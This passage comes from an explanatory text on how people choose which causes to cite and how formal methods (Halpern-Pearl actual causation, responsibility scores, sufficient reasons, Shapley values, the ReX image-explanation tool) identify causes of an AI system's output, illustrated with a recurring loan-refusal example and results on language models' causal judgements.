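| Causes that people would select | 12.76 |
| None | 11.93 |
| Other true causes | 11.01 |

People given true but badly chosen causes did worse than people given no explanation, presumably because they assumed the causes they read about were the important ones. Well-chosen causes helped people generalise, but only modestly, and many still missed part of the rule. Someone who concluded that only urn C mattered would have got 14 predictions right, more than the average in any group.

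### Hidden causes and individual differences

In most of these experiments, participants knew everything that had happened. Outside the laboratory, people often have to work out what happened before they can choose which cause to cite. Droop, Quillien and Bramley (2025) studied both steps together in *Unifying inference and selection in singular causal explanation*. In one of their stories, a contestant passes a cookery test by finishing either a main course or a dessert, provided the judges like the finished dish. The 284 participants could see which dishes the contestant had finished, but had to infer which ones the judges had liked.

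People cited causes they could not observe 61.2% of the time, more often than the effect size model predicted. They preferred the rarer of the observed causes, a usual sign of causal selection. But when the researchers removed the selection part of their computer model and ranked the contributing causes only by how likely they were to have occurred, the model's correlation with people's average choices rose from 0.74 to 0.78. Droop and colleagues suggest that people cite hidden causes to spare listeners the work of inferring them. An AI system that did the same would need to be careful, because it is most likely to be wrong about hidden causes.

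*Unifying inference and selection in causal attribution* reports a later experiment with 215 people, which varied how much participants could infer about the hidden causes. As in earlier work, people chose the rarer cause when the outcome needed both causes and the more common one when either was enough. But the researchers needed several variants of their computer model to capture the patterns in people's choices, and concluded that people balance several considerations when they are unsure what happened.

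The theories also predict averages much better than individuals. Rehder, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, taught 47 students how four hormones in mice affect one another. Each student then made 56 judgements, including how far one hormone was responsible for another. The predictions of a model that combined the sampling rule with the correlation measure had a correlation of about 0.95 with the students' average judgements of responsibility, but an average of only 0.73 with individual students' judgements. The best-fitting value of s also varied widely. Some students stayed close to what had happened to a particular mouse, while about a fifth seemed to ignore it.

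Ana's two causes rank in the same order whatever her value of s is. But in Quillien and Lucas's three-urn games, the top-ranked cause can depend on s, so a system that used the average value of s would sometimes choose a different cause than its user would.

### Do language models pick the same causes?

In 2023, Nie and colleagues published MoCa, a collection of stories from these experiments, and tested language models on it. Each story is labelled with the factors that the experiment had varied, such as whether someone had broken a rule. Newer models agreed with people more often overall than older ones did, but they weighted the factors differently from people.

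*Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (Zhang, Cong and colleagues, 2025) introduces HCR-Bench, a larger test with 1,093 stories. In one, Janet is responsible for oiling a machine and forgets. Kate, who works in another department, notices and does nothing, and the machine breaks down. The language model has to say whether Kate's failure to oil the machine caused the breakdown, and the expected answer is yes.

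Without help, nine language models released between 2023 and early 2025 gave the expected answer 55% to 65% of the time. Always answering yes would have scored 54%. Four people who tried a sample of 100 stories averaged 66%. The two models that reason at length before answering, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, scored lowest, at 57% and 55%.

Zhang and colleagues then had the language models work in steps. A model lists the events in the story and labels each one by whether it was necessary or sufficient for the outcome, whether it broke a norm, and whether someone intended it. A procedure based on the psychological findings turns these labels into an answer. This raised the scores to between 65% and 72%. However, the test favours their method, because GPT-4o had rewritten most of the stories and the researchers had used the same procedure to check that each rewrite led to the expected answer.

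Their trial on the original questions is a better guide, because those answers come from experiments with people. On the questions about causes, the steps raised GPT-4's score from 62% to 75% and GPT-4o's from 55% to 71%. Even on these questions, a perfect score would mean agreeing with the majority every time. A 51–49 split among participants counts as a plain yes or no, which is partly why people averaged only 70% on the full set of questions.

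These scores are weak evidence about the language models of late 2026, which are far more capable. The questions also ask whether one named event was a cause, while an explainer has to choose among several. A more direct test would be to give a language model Ana's application, ask it for one cause, and see whether its answer changes from the missed payment to the large loan when Rule B replaces Rule A.

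## When do people prefer recent or controllable causes?

The calculations so far ranked Ana's two causes by how common each is, which puts the missed payment first under Rule A and the large loan first under Rule B. They left out that the missed payment came long before the loan request, and that Ana can still ask for a smaller loan. Timing and control both affect which events people single out, and timing alone may reverse Ana's ranking under both rules. But much of the evidence comes from asking people how things could have turned out differently, which isn't quite the same as asking what caused them.

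### The last event and the first

In a story published by the psychologists Dale Miller and Saku Gunasegaram in 1990, Jones and Cooper each toss a coin, and each wins £1,000 if the coins match (retold in Segura and McCloy, 2003, *Counterfactual thinking in everyday life situations*). Jones tosses a head, then Cooper tosses a tail, and they win nothing. Most people thought the result could more easily have been different if Cooper had tossed a head than if Jones had tossed a tail. They also expected Cooper to feel guiltier and Jones to blame him, although neither man could control how his coin landed.

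Byrne and colleagues later found that people still undo the second player's turn when the story mentions that player first. So the order of events matters, not just the order in which the story mentions them.

The effect is weaker in everyday stories. Segura and McCloy told 132 students about Maria, who does some household tasks, leaves the house and has a car accident. The students completed a sentence about how she could have avoided it. When Maria had done nine tasks, 26% of the students (about ten out of 39) removed the last one, and at most 10% removed any other. When she had done three, 29% removed the last, but this was not significantly more than the 17% and 19% who removed the other two.

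These studies asked what people would undo. In another 2021 paper, Henne and different co-authors asked 5,507 people about causes in five experiments. Participants tended to pick the more recent event, saying for example that a team won because of its last basket rather than its first. When either event alone would have been enough to produce the outcome, they picked the earlier one.

Henne and his co-authors explain both results by proposing that people imagine the later event going differently while leaving the earlier one as it was. If the outcome needed both events, changing the later one changes the outcome, so the later event seems important. If either was enough, the earlier event still brings about the outcome, so the later one seems to make no difference. As this explanation predicts, asking participants to imagine the earlier event going differently weakened the pattern, and asking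 them to imagine a different later event strengthened it.

Barbara Spellman proposed another explanation in *Crediting Causality* (1997). On her account, people credit each event with how much it changed the probability of the outcome, given what had already happened. In the coin game, the chance of winning is 50% both before and after Jones's toss. Cooper's toss reduces it to zero, so Cooper gets all the credit for the loss. The account also covers chains in which each event leads to the next. The first event in such a chain may make the rest likely, and earlier studies had found that people favour it. In four experiments, college students' causal judgements followed this pattern in both kinds of sequence. The order in which people learned about the events also affected their answers, so the order of reasons in a bank's letter may influence which one Ana takes to be the cause.

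### Double prevention

*Double prevention* means stopping something that would have prevented an outcome. For example, Pam throws a ball at a window and Tom is about to block it, but John accidentally falls into Tom and the window breaks. People tend to say that Pam's throw caused the window to break and that John's fall didn't, although the window would have survived if either event hadn't happened. Some philosophers and psychologists have concluded that people have two concepts of causation, one for events that physically produce an outcome and another for events that the outcome only depends on.

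Timing affects these judgements too. Thanawala and Erb (2024) used a story in which Anna puts a package on a conveyor belt. Brad turns on a scanner that would block the package, and Clara disconnects the scanner, so the package gets through. They varied the order of the three acts.

| Order of the acts | Whom people rated as more of a cause |
|---|---|
| Brad, Anna, Clara | Clara |
| Anna, Brad, Clara | Clara |
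| Brad, Clara, Anna | Anna |
| Anna, Clara, Brad | Anna |

A simple preference for recent events explains the first three rows but not the last, where people favoured Anna even though Clara acted after her.

*A counterfactual explanation for recency effects in double prevention scenarios*, a 2025 reply by Quillien, O'Neill and Henne, explains all four rows with the effect size model. The reply lets stability, the probability of keeping an event as it was, depend on the event's place in the order. The best-fitting values were 0.92 for the first event, 0.71 for the second and 0.17 for the third. In the last row, Brad acts third, so people often imagine him leaving the scanner off. In those imagined cases the package arrives whatever Clara does, so her act seems less important.

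Their model's predictions correlated at 0.88 with people's average ratings, compared with 0.81 for a version that simply added a bonus for recent events. The models had only eight averages to predict, and on a measure that penalises extra parameters the lead was about one and a half times its standard error. The reply shows that one concept of causation can account for these judgements, but it doesn't rule out the simpler explanation.

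### Timing in Ana's case

Suppose people treat Ana's missed payment as the first event and her loan request as the second, with stabilities of 0.92 and 0.71. The probability of imagining that she missed the payment is then 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.1 = 0.928. The probability of imagining that she asked for a large loan is 0.71 + 0.29 × 0.4 = 0.826. The table compares the resulting causal strengths with the earlier ones, which used a stability of 0.73 for both events. The bottom row applies Spellman's account, with the payment as the first event.

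| Method | Rule A, payment | Rule A, loan | Rule B, payment | Rule B, loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect size, equal stability | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Effect size, older event more stable | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Change in the probability of refusal | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0 |

For example, under Rule A an applicant we know nothing about has a 4% chance of being refused. The missed payment raises this to 40%, an increase of 36 percentage points, and the large request then raises it to 100%, an increase of 60 points.

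Both methods that take timing into account reverse the earlier ranking, favouring the loan under Rule A and the payment under Rule B. In the effect size model, the ranking reverses once people redraw the request more than 1.5 times as often as the payment. With the values from the conveyor belt, they redraw it 3.6 times as often, but these values may not carry over from a package to a loan. A system that imitates people's choices would need to know how much weight its users give to recency as well as to rarity.

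It would also need to decide which dates count. The bank's program reads both facts from Ana's file at once, so the payment came earlier in her life but not in the computation. When an AI agent takes hundreds of actions in a row, their order is part of how the outcome came about, and finding the decisive step is a separate problem.

### Tracing an outcome back to a choice

Whether someone could control an event can matter more than when it happened. In 1991, Girotto, Legrenzi and Rizzo gave people a story about Mr Bianchi, who comes home from work too late to save his wife. Some of his delays, such as a log across the road, were outside his control, but he had also chosen to stop at a bar. When people imagined how his wife might have lived, they tended to undo that choice. Segura and McCloy cite this work as evidence that controllability has a stronger effect than the order of events.

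McCloy and Byrne (2000), in *Counterfactual thinking about controllable events*, found that people undo inappropriate actions more often than appropriate ones, even when the actor controlled both. Segura and McCloy found something similar in their second experiment, with 117 students. Eight of Maria's nine tasks were housework and the other was reading a magazine. Overall, 30% of the students removed the magazine, while only 9% removed the next most popular choice, cleaning the fridge. Students removed the magazine most often when it came last (40%), less often when it came first (31%) and least often when it was in the middle (19%).

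In other experiments, participants judged directly which cause best explained an outcome. In *Selecting explanations from causal chains* (Hilton, McClure and Sutton, 2010), people tended to prefer the more recent cause when every event in a chain was physical. But if the chain began with a human action, they traced the outcome back to that action. For instance, they might say a spark from a broken cable caused a fire, but if somebody had cut the cable, they might cite that instead.

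In four earlier experiments, McClure, Hilton and Sutton (*Judgments of voluntary and physical causes in causal chains*, 2007) found that people's ratings of how far society could control each cause accounted for the preference for voluntary acts, while measures of how much the cause raised the probability of the outcome generally did not. An explanation that mentions someone cutting a cable draws attention to an act we can deter. The 2010 study found that probability does play some part. Judgements of whether a cause was sufficient for the outcome predicted people's preferences better than judgements of how closely the cause and outcome were associated, and explained part of the preference for voluntary acts.

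To apply these findings to AI, we must decide whose choice to cite. The last events before Ana was refused took place inside a computer. The earlier causes go back to her request and her missed payment, but also to the manager who adopted Rule A and the engineers who built the model. All of these are human acts or failures to act. A letter that mentions only what Ana did is true, but it draws attention away from what the bank decided. Some people may also trace the causes back only as far as the program and treat its output as its own choice. The experiments on fires and delayed husbands can't show how often that happens.

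### Undoing an event and calling it the cause

The stories about Jones, Maria and Mr Bianchi show what people change in imagination. In *Counterfactual Thinking and Ascriptions of Cause and Preventability*, Mandel and Lehman (1996) compared such changes with people's judgements in three studies and found that they overlapped mainly with thoughts about how the outcome could have been prevented. In *When Possibility Informs Reality*, Mandel and Spellman say that people who imagine alternatives look for ways to prevent a bad or uncommon outcome, while people who think about causes look for things that tend to go with the outcome. For example, it is easy to wish that the other Mr Jones, who died in a crash, had taken his usual route home, but it would be odd to call his route the cause when a teenager on drugs had driven into him.

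Control can widen this gap. An enabling condition makes an outcome possible without bringing it about, as dry leaves do for a fire started by a match. Frosch, Hancock and Egan (2015) varied whether the characters in their stories could control the cause, the enabling condition or both. When the characters could control only one, participants more often imagined that one being different, even if it was the enabling condition.

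Researchers disagree about whether imagining alternatives changes what people call the cause. In three experiments, Mandel (2003) asked some participants what a person could have done to change an outcome and others what the person had done that led to it. The two groups' causal judgements did not reliably differ. Henne's 2021 experiments found an effect, but they directed people's attention to one of two events, whereas Mandel's participants all thought about the same person. Both results could be right if imagining an alternative to one event mainly affects how people judge it relative to another.

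The evidence is also limited for anyone designing explanations for users, because most participants were reading about someone else. *Postdecisional counterfactual thinking by actors and readers* (Girotto, Ferrante and colleagues) reports eight studies comparing readers with people who had made the decision themselves. To undo a bad ending, readers imagined the main character making a different choice. *Counterfactual thoughts by experienced, observed and narrated events* (Girotto, 2011) reports four more studies, in which someone picks the harder of two tasks and fails. Readers imagined the person picking the easier task, while people who watched or made the attempt imagined other ways of solving the hard one.

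So a stranger who reads about Ana might say that she should have asked for less, while Ana wonders how she could have got the loan she wanted. A smaller loan might be easy to get but useless to her.

### Control then and control now

Mr Bianchi could have driven past the bar, but he can't do so now. The stories measure this past control, which is closely tied to blame. A person who wants a different decision next time needs to know what she can still change. That often differs from what she could have changed in the past, as some possible reasons for a refusal show.

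| Possible cause of a refusal | Could Ana have controlled it then? | Can she change it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Her missed payment | Probably | No |
| The size of the loan | Yes | Yes |
| Another lender's mistake in her credit record | No | Yes, if she can get it corrected |
| The bank's choice of rule | No | No, but the bank can |

A program shouldn't use a single score for controllability, because the causes Ana could have controlled may not be ones she can act on now. If it prefers causes she could have controlled, it may cite the missed payment, which she can no longer change. It may also leave out the mistake in her credit record because it wasn't her fault, although correcting it could get her the loan. What she can change now also depends on her circumstances, since she can ask for less only if a smaller loan would cover what she needs.

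### What users of AI systems look for

In *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) studied what people without technical knowledge want from explanations. They interviewed 32 adults around Vancouver, for just over an hour each on average, about four imagined uses of AI: pricing a house, predicting diabetes, driving a car and identifying birds. Participants chose and ranked cards showing different kinds of explanation, such as a chart of the most important inputs or an example of an input that would change the result. The cards showed mock-ups, not output from a working model.

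When the prediction was about them, people looked for inputs they could control and ignored the rest. One participant pointed out that they could lose weight but not get younger. Another felt more positive after seeing that some risk factors for diabetes could be changed. A third was disappointed by an explanation that relied on the size of the house and the number of rooms, because they could do nothing about either.

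However, the researchers had given participants in these parts of the interview the aim of lowering their risk of diabetes or raising the price of their house, so it is not surprising that they asked about causes they could control. When the aim was to check the diabetes program for bias, one participant wanted to know whether the prediction was affected by gender, age and ethnicity, which a user can do little about. The interviews therefore support citing controllable causes to someone who wants to change the result, but not to everyone who asks why.

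Many participants also assumed that the inputs the program relied on caused the real-world outcome. One saw that body weight counted for more than exercise and planned to change their diet instead of going to the gym every day. But an input can raise the predicted risk merely because it tends to accompany the disease. Changing it would then lower the predicted risk without making anyone healthier. Jin and colleagues suggest that designers warn users about this. Ana's case is simpler because she wants a different decision from the bank, and under Rule A a smaller request is certain to produce one.

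Swamy, Romano and colleagues (2024), in *illuMinaTE*, put the psychological criteria into instructions for language models. Their system predicts whether a student will pass an online course from records of the student's first five weeks. Standard methods identify the inputs that mattered most to the prediction, and a language model then selects some of them and writes feedback. One of eight sets of instructions was to prefer abnormal causes, recent events and things the student could control. Others used different theories, such as contrastive explanation.

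The researchers tested six of the eight versions on 114 university students and told them that the feedback concerned their own courses. Students repeatedly chose among four explanations, three written by a language model and one that presented the output of a standard method more directly. They preferred one of the language model's explanations 89.52% of the time, but choosing at random would have given 75%. The fourth explanation was also hard to read, with input names such as "StdTimeBetweenSessions".

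Students' ratings did not differ significantly between the theories, so the study provides no evidence that citing recent or controllable causes helped. But it was a weak test of both. One set of instructions combined recency and control with abnormality, so their effects can't be separated. Nearly all the inputs described things students do, such as watching videos and attempting problems, so preferring controllable causes would have excluded very little. In the published examples for one student, the feedback cites largely the same unsolved problems and weak quiz results whichever theory the model followed.

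Swamy and colleagues also asked students what they would do next and simulated how those actions would affect their predicted results. The average gains were largest after feedback based on contrast (28.2%) and necessity (24.9%), not after the feedback whose instructions mentioned control. A second program predicted these gains for six students' records, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone learned more.

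The instructions require the language model to select one explanation that is abnormal, recent and controllable. Neither of Ana's causes is all three, so anyone who writes such instructions for a bank will have to say which criterion takes priority. This problem may have been hard to see in the student data.

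## How can a system work out which inputs caused its output?

A system needs to know what caused its output before it can use rarity, timing and control to choose among the causes. One way to find out is to check whether the bank would still have refused Ana without a given fact. Lawyers call this the but-for test. It works under Rule A but finds no cause under Rule B. Computer scientists have proposed several better methods, which give different answers for Ana.

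### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published the most influential definition of an actual cause in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, changed it again. In every version, a set of facts is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The facts and the outcome both happened.
2. If we changed the facts, perhaps while holding some other variables fixed, the outcome would not happen.
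3. No smaller set of these facts would meet the other conditions.

The third condition excludes irrelevant events from a cause. Without it, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, the combination of dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

The versions differ in the second condition. The 2005 version lets us hold other variables at values they did not actually have. As a safeguard, it requires that the outcome still happen if we make any of these changes but leave the candidate facts alone. The 2015 version lets us hold other variables only at their actual values, so it does not need this safeguard.

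The versions agree about Rule A. The bank would have approved Ana with a clean record or with a smaller request, so each fact is a cause. They disagree about Rule B:

- *2005 version.* Suppose Ana had asked for a small loan. The decision would then have depended on her record, so the missed payment is a cause. By the same argument, so is the large loan.
- *2015 version.* Ana did ask for a large loan, so we can't suppose otherwise while testing the payment. Only changing both facts would lead to approval. The cause is therefore the pair, and each fact is only part of a cause.

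The 2015 version is more useful to Ana because it shows that she needed to change only one fact under Rule A but both facts under Rule B. The 2005 version lists the same two causes under both rules.

Both versions can also handle a case like that of Suzy and Billy, where one rock breaks the bottle before the other arrives. Suppose the bank's program applies Rule B by checking the payment record first and stops if it finds a missed payment, so it never reaches Ana's loan request. To represent this, we add two variables to the causal model, one for a refusal at the first check and one for a refusal at the second. For Ana, the first is 1 and the second is 0. If we hold the second at 0 and give her a clean record, the program doesn't refuse her, so the missed payment is a cause. If we change her loan request instead, the program still refuses her at the first check, so the missed payment is now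 the only cause.

This is an accurate account of what the program did, but it could mislead Ana. If she had paid on time, the program would have gone on to the second check and refused her because of the size of the loan. A bank that reports the actual cause should also tell her whether removing it would have changed the decision.

The example also shows that the answer depends on which variables the causal model includes. Halpern accepts this because anyone who adds variables for the mechanism presumably cares how the outcome came about. He also writes that he knows of no convincing way to show that a definition is the right one, and argues only that his is useful. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) compares twelve formal definitions, one of them equivalent to Halpern's latest. Many of the cases on which these definitions disagree involve chains of events, and can't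 arise when independent inputs directly affect an output.

### Degrees of responsibility

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern score how responsible each cause is for an outcome, rather than only determining whether it is a cause. A cause's responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that must change before the outcome depends on that cause. Anything that is not a cause has a responsibility of 0. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other votes must switch before any one vote is decisive, so each vote has a responsibility of 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each winning vote is already decisive and has a responsibility of 1.

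Under Rule A, each of Ana's facts is decisive as things stand, so each scores 1. Under Rule B, one fact must change before the other becomes decisive, so each scores 1/2. The scores differ between the rules, but the payment and the loan score the same under each rule because the score depends on the number of changes, not on how likely they are.

Some evidence suggests that people judge responsibility this way. Miller describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a triangle-counting game. Chockler and Halpern's model was better at predicting how people divided responsibility than either a simple but-for test or a model based on how far each player's count was from the right number.

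Chockler and Halpern define *blame* as the responsibility a person should have expected before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The one with the live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. If Ana knew about her missed payment and thought Rules A and B equally likely, her degree of blame for asking for a large loan would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. This isn't a moral judgement, since the definition ignores her intentions and what else she could have done.

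### Explanations for a particular listener

The definition of explanation in Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations*, which depends on what the listener already knows, builds on their definition of a cause. Halpern later revised its conditions. As Halpern (2024), in *Mathematical Explanations*, sets them out, a set of facts explains an outcome if:

- making the facts true would bring about the outcome in every situation the listener considers possible;
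- wherever the facts and the outcome occur together, at least one of the facts is a cause or part of one;
- no fact is redundant;
- the listener considers it possible that the facts and the outcome both hold.

A new loan officer knows the bank's rule but has not seen Ana's file. Under Rule A, only the two facts together explain the refusal to the officer, because neither guarantees it alone. Under Rule B, each fact explains it by itself. The 2015 definition of causes gives the opposite pattern, with two separate causes under Rule A and one joint cause under Rule B.

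If the officer knows that the bank uses Rule A and that it refused Ana, he can work out both facts. Halpern calls an explanation trivial if the listener could infer it from the outcome in this way.

Few explanations meet these conditions in every possible situation, so Halpern and Pearl also define *partial explanations*, which have a goodness score. Suppose we see that Victoria has a tan and learn that she took a holiday in the Canary Islands. The holiday probably explains the tan, but she might have had bad weather there and gone to a tanning salon. If there is a 90% chance that the islands were sunny, given her tan and her trip, the holiday is a partial explanation with a goodness of 0.9.

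The later version has two scores. One is the probability that the stated facts include a cause, or part of one, when those facts are true and the outcome occurs. The other is the probability that making the facts true would bring about the outcome. The scores below are for the loan officer, who considers all four types of applicant possible.

| Stated reason | Includes a cause (A) | Brings about refusal (A) | Includes a cause (B) | Brings about refusal (B) |
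|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Large loan | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | Redundant | Redundant |

Under Rule A, the missed payment is the better partial explanation if the letter can give only one reason. The necessity-sufficiency model uses the same figures, 0.4 and 0.1, for sufficiency. Under Rule B, the scores are tied, so the bank would need another criterion to choose.

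A goodness score isn't enough to judge an explanation. The presence of oxygen is almost certain to be among the causes of a fire, but it makes the fire hardly any more likely. Halpern and Pearl therefore define *explanatory power* as the probability, before anyone knows the outcome, that the outcome will happen and the stated fact will be a cause of it. They criticise an earlier measure by the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, which is based only on how probable the fact makes the outcome, because it would rate a falling barometer as a very good explanation of rain. On their measure, the barometer's explanatory power is zero. They acknowledge that explanations with more power tend to be more specific and so less likely to be true, and they offer no rule for balancing power against probability.

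### Sufficient reasons and Shapley values

Researchers who use formal logic to explain AI systems look for *sufficient reasons*, also called abductive explanations or prime implicants. A sufficient reason is a smallest set of input values that guarantees the output whatever the other inputs are. Under Rule A, Ana's only sufficient reason contains both facts. Under Rule B, she has two, each containing one fact.

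Logicians also look for the smallest sets of inputs that could change the output if altered. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) prove that these sets are the actual causes under the 2015 definition when inputs are independent and feed directly into the output. They also prove that sufficient reasons match a form of causal explanation in which the listener considers every input possible, so the two traditions had largely been studying the same things.

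Many explanation tools instead estimate *Shapley values*, which come from game theory and divide an output among the inputs. We start with a baseline application, replace its facts with Ana's one at a time, and record how much each replacement raises the chance of refusal. A fact's Shapley value is its average effect over all the orders in which we could make the replacements.

Suppose the baseline has no missed payment and a small loan. The second fact we put in triggers the refusal under Rule A, while the first does under Rule B. Each fact goes first in one order and second in the other, so each gets one half under both rules. Someone who saw only these values could not tell whether Ana needed to change one fact or both.

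Many tools use the average over a population as the baseline instead. Under Rule A, the chance of refusal starts at 4%. Adding the missed payment first raises it by 36 percentage points, to 40%. Adding it after the large loan raises it by 90 points, from 10% to 100%. The missed payment gets the average of the two, 0.63. The loan adds 6 points if it goes first and 60 if it goes second, so it gets 0.33. Under Rule B, the chance starts at 46%. Whichever fact is added first raises it to 100% and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.27.

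| Method | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Payment and loan, separately | Neither |
| Actual causes, 2005 version | Payment and loan, separately | Payment and loan, separately |
| Actual causes, 2015 version | Payment and loan, separately | The two together |
| Responsibility | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| Sufficient reasons | The two together | Payment and loan, separately |
| Shapley values, fixed baseline | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |
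| Shapley values, population average | Payment 0.63, loan 0.33 | 0.27 each |

### A baseline is a foil

To see where the population figures come from, we can calculate Ana's Shapley values under Rule A against each type of applicant separately.

| Ana compared with | Applicants per 1,000 | Payment | Loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with the same two facts | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Herself last month (missed payment, small loan) | 60 | 0 | 1 |
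| Her sister (clean record, large loan) | 360 | 1 | 0 |
| Her neighbour (clean record, small loan) | 540 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Comparing Ana with her sister and with herself last month gives the same answers as Lipton's Difference Condition. The values 0.63 and 0.33 are the averages of these rows, weighted by the number of applicants. The payment gets the larger value mainly because far more applicants resemble Ana's sister than resemble Ana last month.

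Anyone who chooses a baseline therefore also chooses a foil, even if they don't mean to. Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that the usual method explains why the system gave this output rather than the average output. They add that there may be no case with the average output. At Ana's bank, for example, the average is a 4% refusal rate, but each applicant is either refused or not.

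Merrick and Taly (2019) argue in *The Explanation Game* that the person asking should choose the comparison cases, rather than leave the choice to the software. If Ana asks why the bank refused her when it approved others, the comparison should include only approved applicants. The values then become 0.66 for the payment and 0.34 for the loan under Rule A, and 0.5 each under Rule B. The earlier 0.27 was lower only because 46% of the comparisons were with people the bank had also refused. Even with this better comparison, the Rule B values don't show that either fact alone was enough to refuse her, so the bank would still have to state the rule.

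### From two inputs to fifty thousand

A program can try all four combinations of two yes-or-no inputs, but a photograph has too many combinations of pixels to try. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, it has 50,176 pixels, and the number of ways to select some of them has more than 15,000 digits. Halpern proved that even checking whether one fact is a cause under his 2015 definition is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Checking under the 2005 version is harder. Kelly and Chockler proved similar results for sufficient reasons. Logic-based tools can find sufficient reasons efficiently for some simple kinds of model, such as those in which raising an input never lowers the output. Rules A and B have this property, but image classifiers do not.

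Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, treat a classifier as a simple causal model in which the pixels are the inputs, the label is the output, and the possible situations are the images it might receive. They prove that if no pixel affects another, a program looking for a full explanation only has to check that the chosen pixels guarantee the label and that none of them is redundant, because the condition about causes then follows.

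In Chockler and Halpern's example, a classifier labels a photograph as a cat. The ears and nose might be enough for this label, but so might the tail and hind paws, or the front paws and fur. This resembles Rule B, with several sufficient reasons for one output. Mothilal and others' earlier adaptation of Halpern's definition would accept only all three groups of features together as an explanation. Chockler and Halpern consider this unreasonable, since each group is a good explanation on its own.

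Chockler and Halpern also consider a classifier that finds no tumour in a brain scan. If most scans in the comparison are healthy, almost any pixel would seem to explain this result, because the classifier would probably have found no tumour whatever the pixel's value. They suggest comparing the scan with those of patients whom doctors suspected of having tumours, and requiring both goodness scores to be very close to 1. The explanation would then have to cover all the most likely tumour sites. They knew of no tool that could explain an absence in this way.

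In practice, programs have to approximate. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, describe a tool called ReX, in work that reached its journal version in June 2026. ReX needs no access to the inside of the network, so it can cite only inputs. It works as follows:

1. It divides the image at random into four rectangles and gives the classifier every combination of visible and masked rectangles.
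2. It scores each rectangle by how few others must be visible with it to produce the original label. A rectangle that is enough by itself scores 1, and if two are needed, each scores 1/2.
3. It divides the high-scoring rectangles again and repeats the process until the pieces are tiny.
4. It starts again from other random divisions, averages the scores and ranks the pixels.
5. It masks the whole image, then restores pixels from the top of the ranking until the original label returns.

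ReX's score measures sufficiency, so it would rank the rules in the opposite order from the original responsibility score. Each of Ana's facts would get 1/2 under Rule A and 1 under Rule B. A bank that reports a "responsibility score" would need to say which kind it means.

The number of times ReX has to run the classifier grows only in proportion to the number of pixels. ReX's explanations cover 3% to 5% of the image on average. In a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of it, the area around the rear tyre was enough for the label "bus". The area around the front tyre was enough only when combined with a sliver of the rear tyre.

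### How much does a small explanation leave out?

Kelly and Chockler's experiments show that such small explanations can fail when more of the input is visible. In one photograph, a small patch of pixels was enough for a classifier to recognise a ladybird when everything else was masked. When the researchers restored a few more of the photograph's pixels, the label changed to a young newt. The patch did not guarantee the label, so it was not a sufficient reason in the strict sense. The mask is another baseline, and a different mask might have produced a different explanation.

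The classifier may also be much less confident about the patch than about the whole image. It recognised a washbasin with a confidence of 0.6 from the whole image but only 0.04 from the patch that ReX found. To measure this gap, Kelly and Chockler extended ReX to find *complete explanations*, which are sets of pixels that are enough to produce the label and whose removal changes it. They then added pixels until the confidence matched the original. On average, ReX needed about 4% of the image to reproduce the label but 53% to match the confidence. Finding all these sets took about six seconds per image on two of the three classifiers and 16 seconds on the third.

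The classifier's new label after the pixels cited in an explanation are masked can also show what those pixels explain. In one image of a colobus monkey, masking the pixels responsible for the label, mostly around the muzzle, made the classifier label it a guenon, another kind of monkey. Those pixels therefore explain why it chose colobus rather than guenon, but not why it labelled the animal a monkey.

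*Searching for Actual Causes* (2025) offers approximate algorithms for finding causes in more general causal models, and users can adjust the algorithms' precision. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses ReX's explanations in a form of counterfactual search that builds altered medical images.

### Correlated inputs

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar colours, but masking one doesn't change the others. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues therefore treat pixels as correlated but causally independent. The inputs to a loan decision may not be independent. If the bank's software calculates a ratio of debt to income from the amount requested, changing the amount also changes the ratio. A program that changed only one of them would be testing a combination that no real application could produce.

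Correlation can also lead a program to credit an input that the model never used. Suppose the bank adopts a third rule and refuses everyone who asks for a large loan, whatever their record. Of all applicants, 40% still ask for one, but among those who have missed a payment the figure is now 80%. We can calculate Ana's Shapley values in two ways:

- *Draw the loan size from all applicants.* Putting in the missed payment leaves the chance of refusal at 40%, so the payment gets 0 and the loan gets 0.6.
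- *Draw the loan size from applicants who share the facts already put in.* Putting in the missed payment first raises the chance of refusal from 40% to 80%. The payment gets 0.2 and the loan 0.4.

The second calculation gives the payment a third of the credit, although the rule ignores the payment. This calculation would be a poor basis for a letter explaining the bank's decision, because Ana might think a clean record would have helped.

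Watson (2021), in *Rational Shapley Values*, recommends the first method for explaining a model and a third method, which uses interventions, for explaining the process in the world that produced the data. If missing a payment leads people to ask for larger loans, perhaps to clear their debts, the third method also gives the missed payment 0.2. If low income causes both the missed payment and the larger request, it gives the missed payment 0, because changing someone's record would not change how much they asked for. To use this method, the bank would need to know at least part of the causal structure among its applicants, which it can't learn from its lending model.

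The distinction between the model and the world also affects what the bank can truthfully write. M represents an entry in Ana's file. If another lender reported a missed payment by mistake, that entry caused the refusal under Rule A even though Ana paid on time. The bank could then truthfully give the cause as "our records show a missed payment", but not as "you missed a payment". Mentioning the records also gives her a reason to check them.

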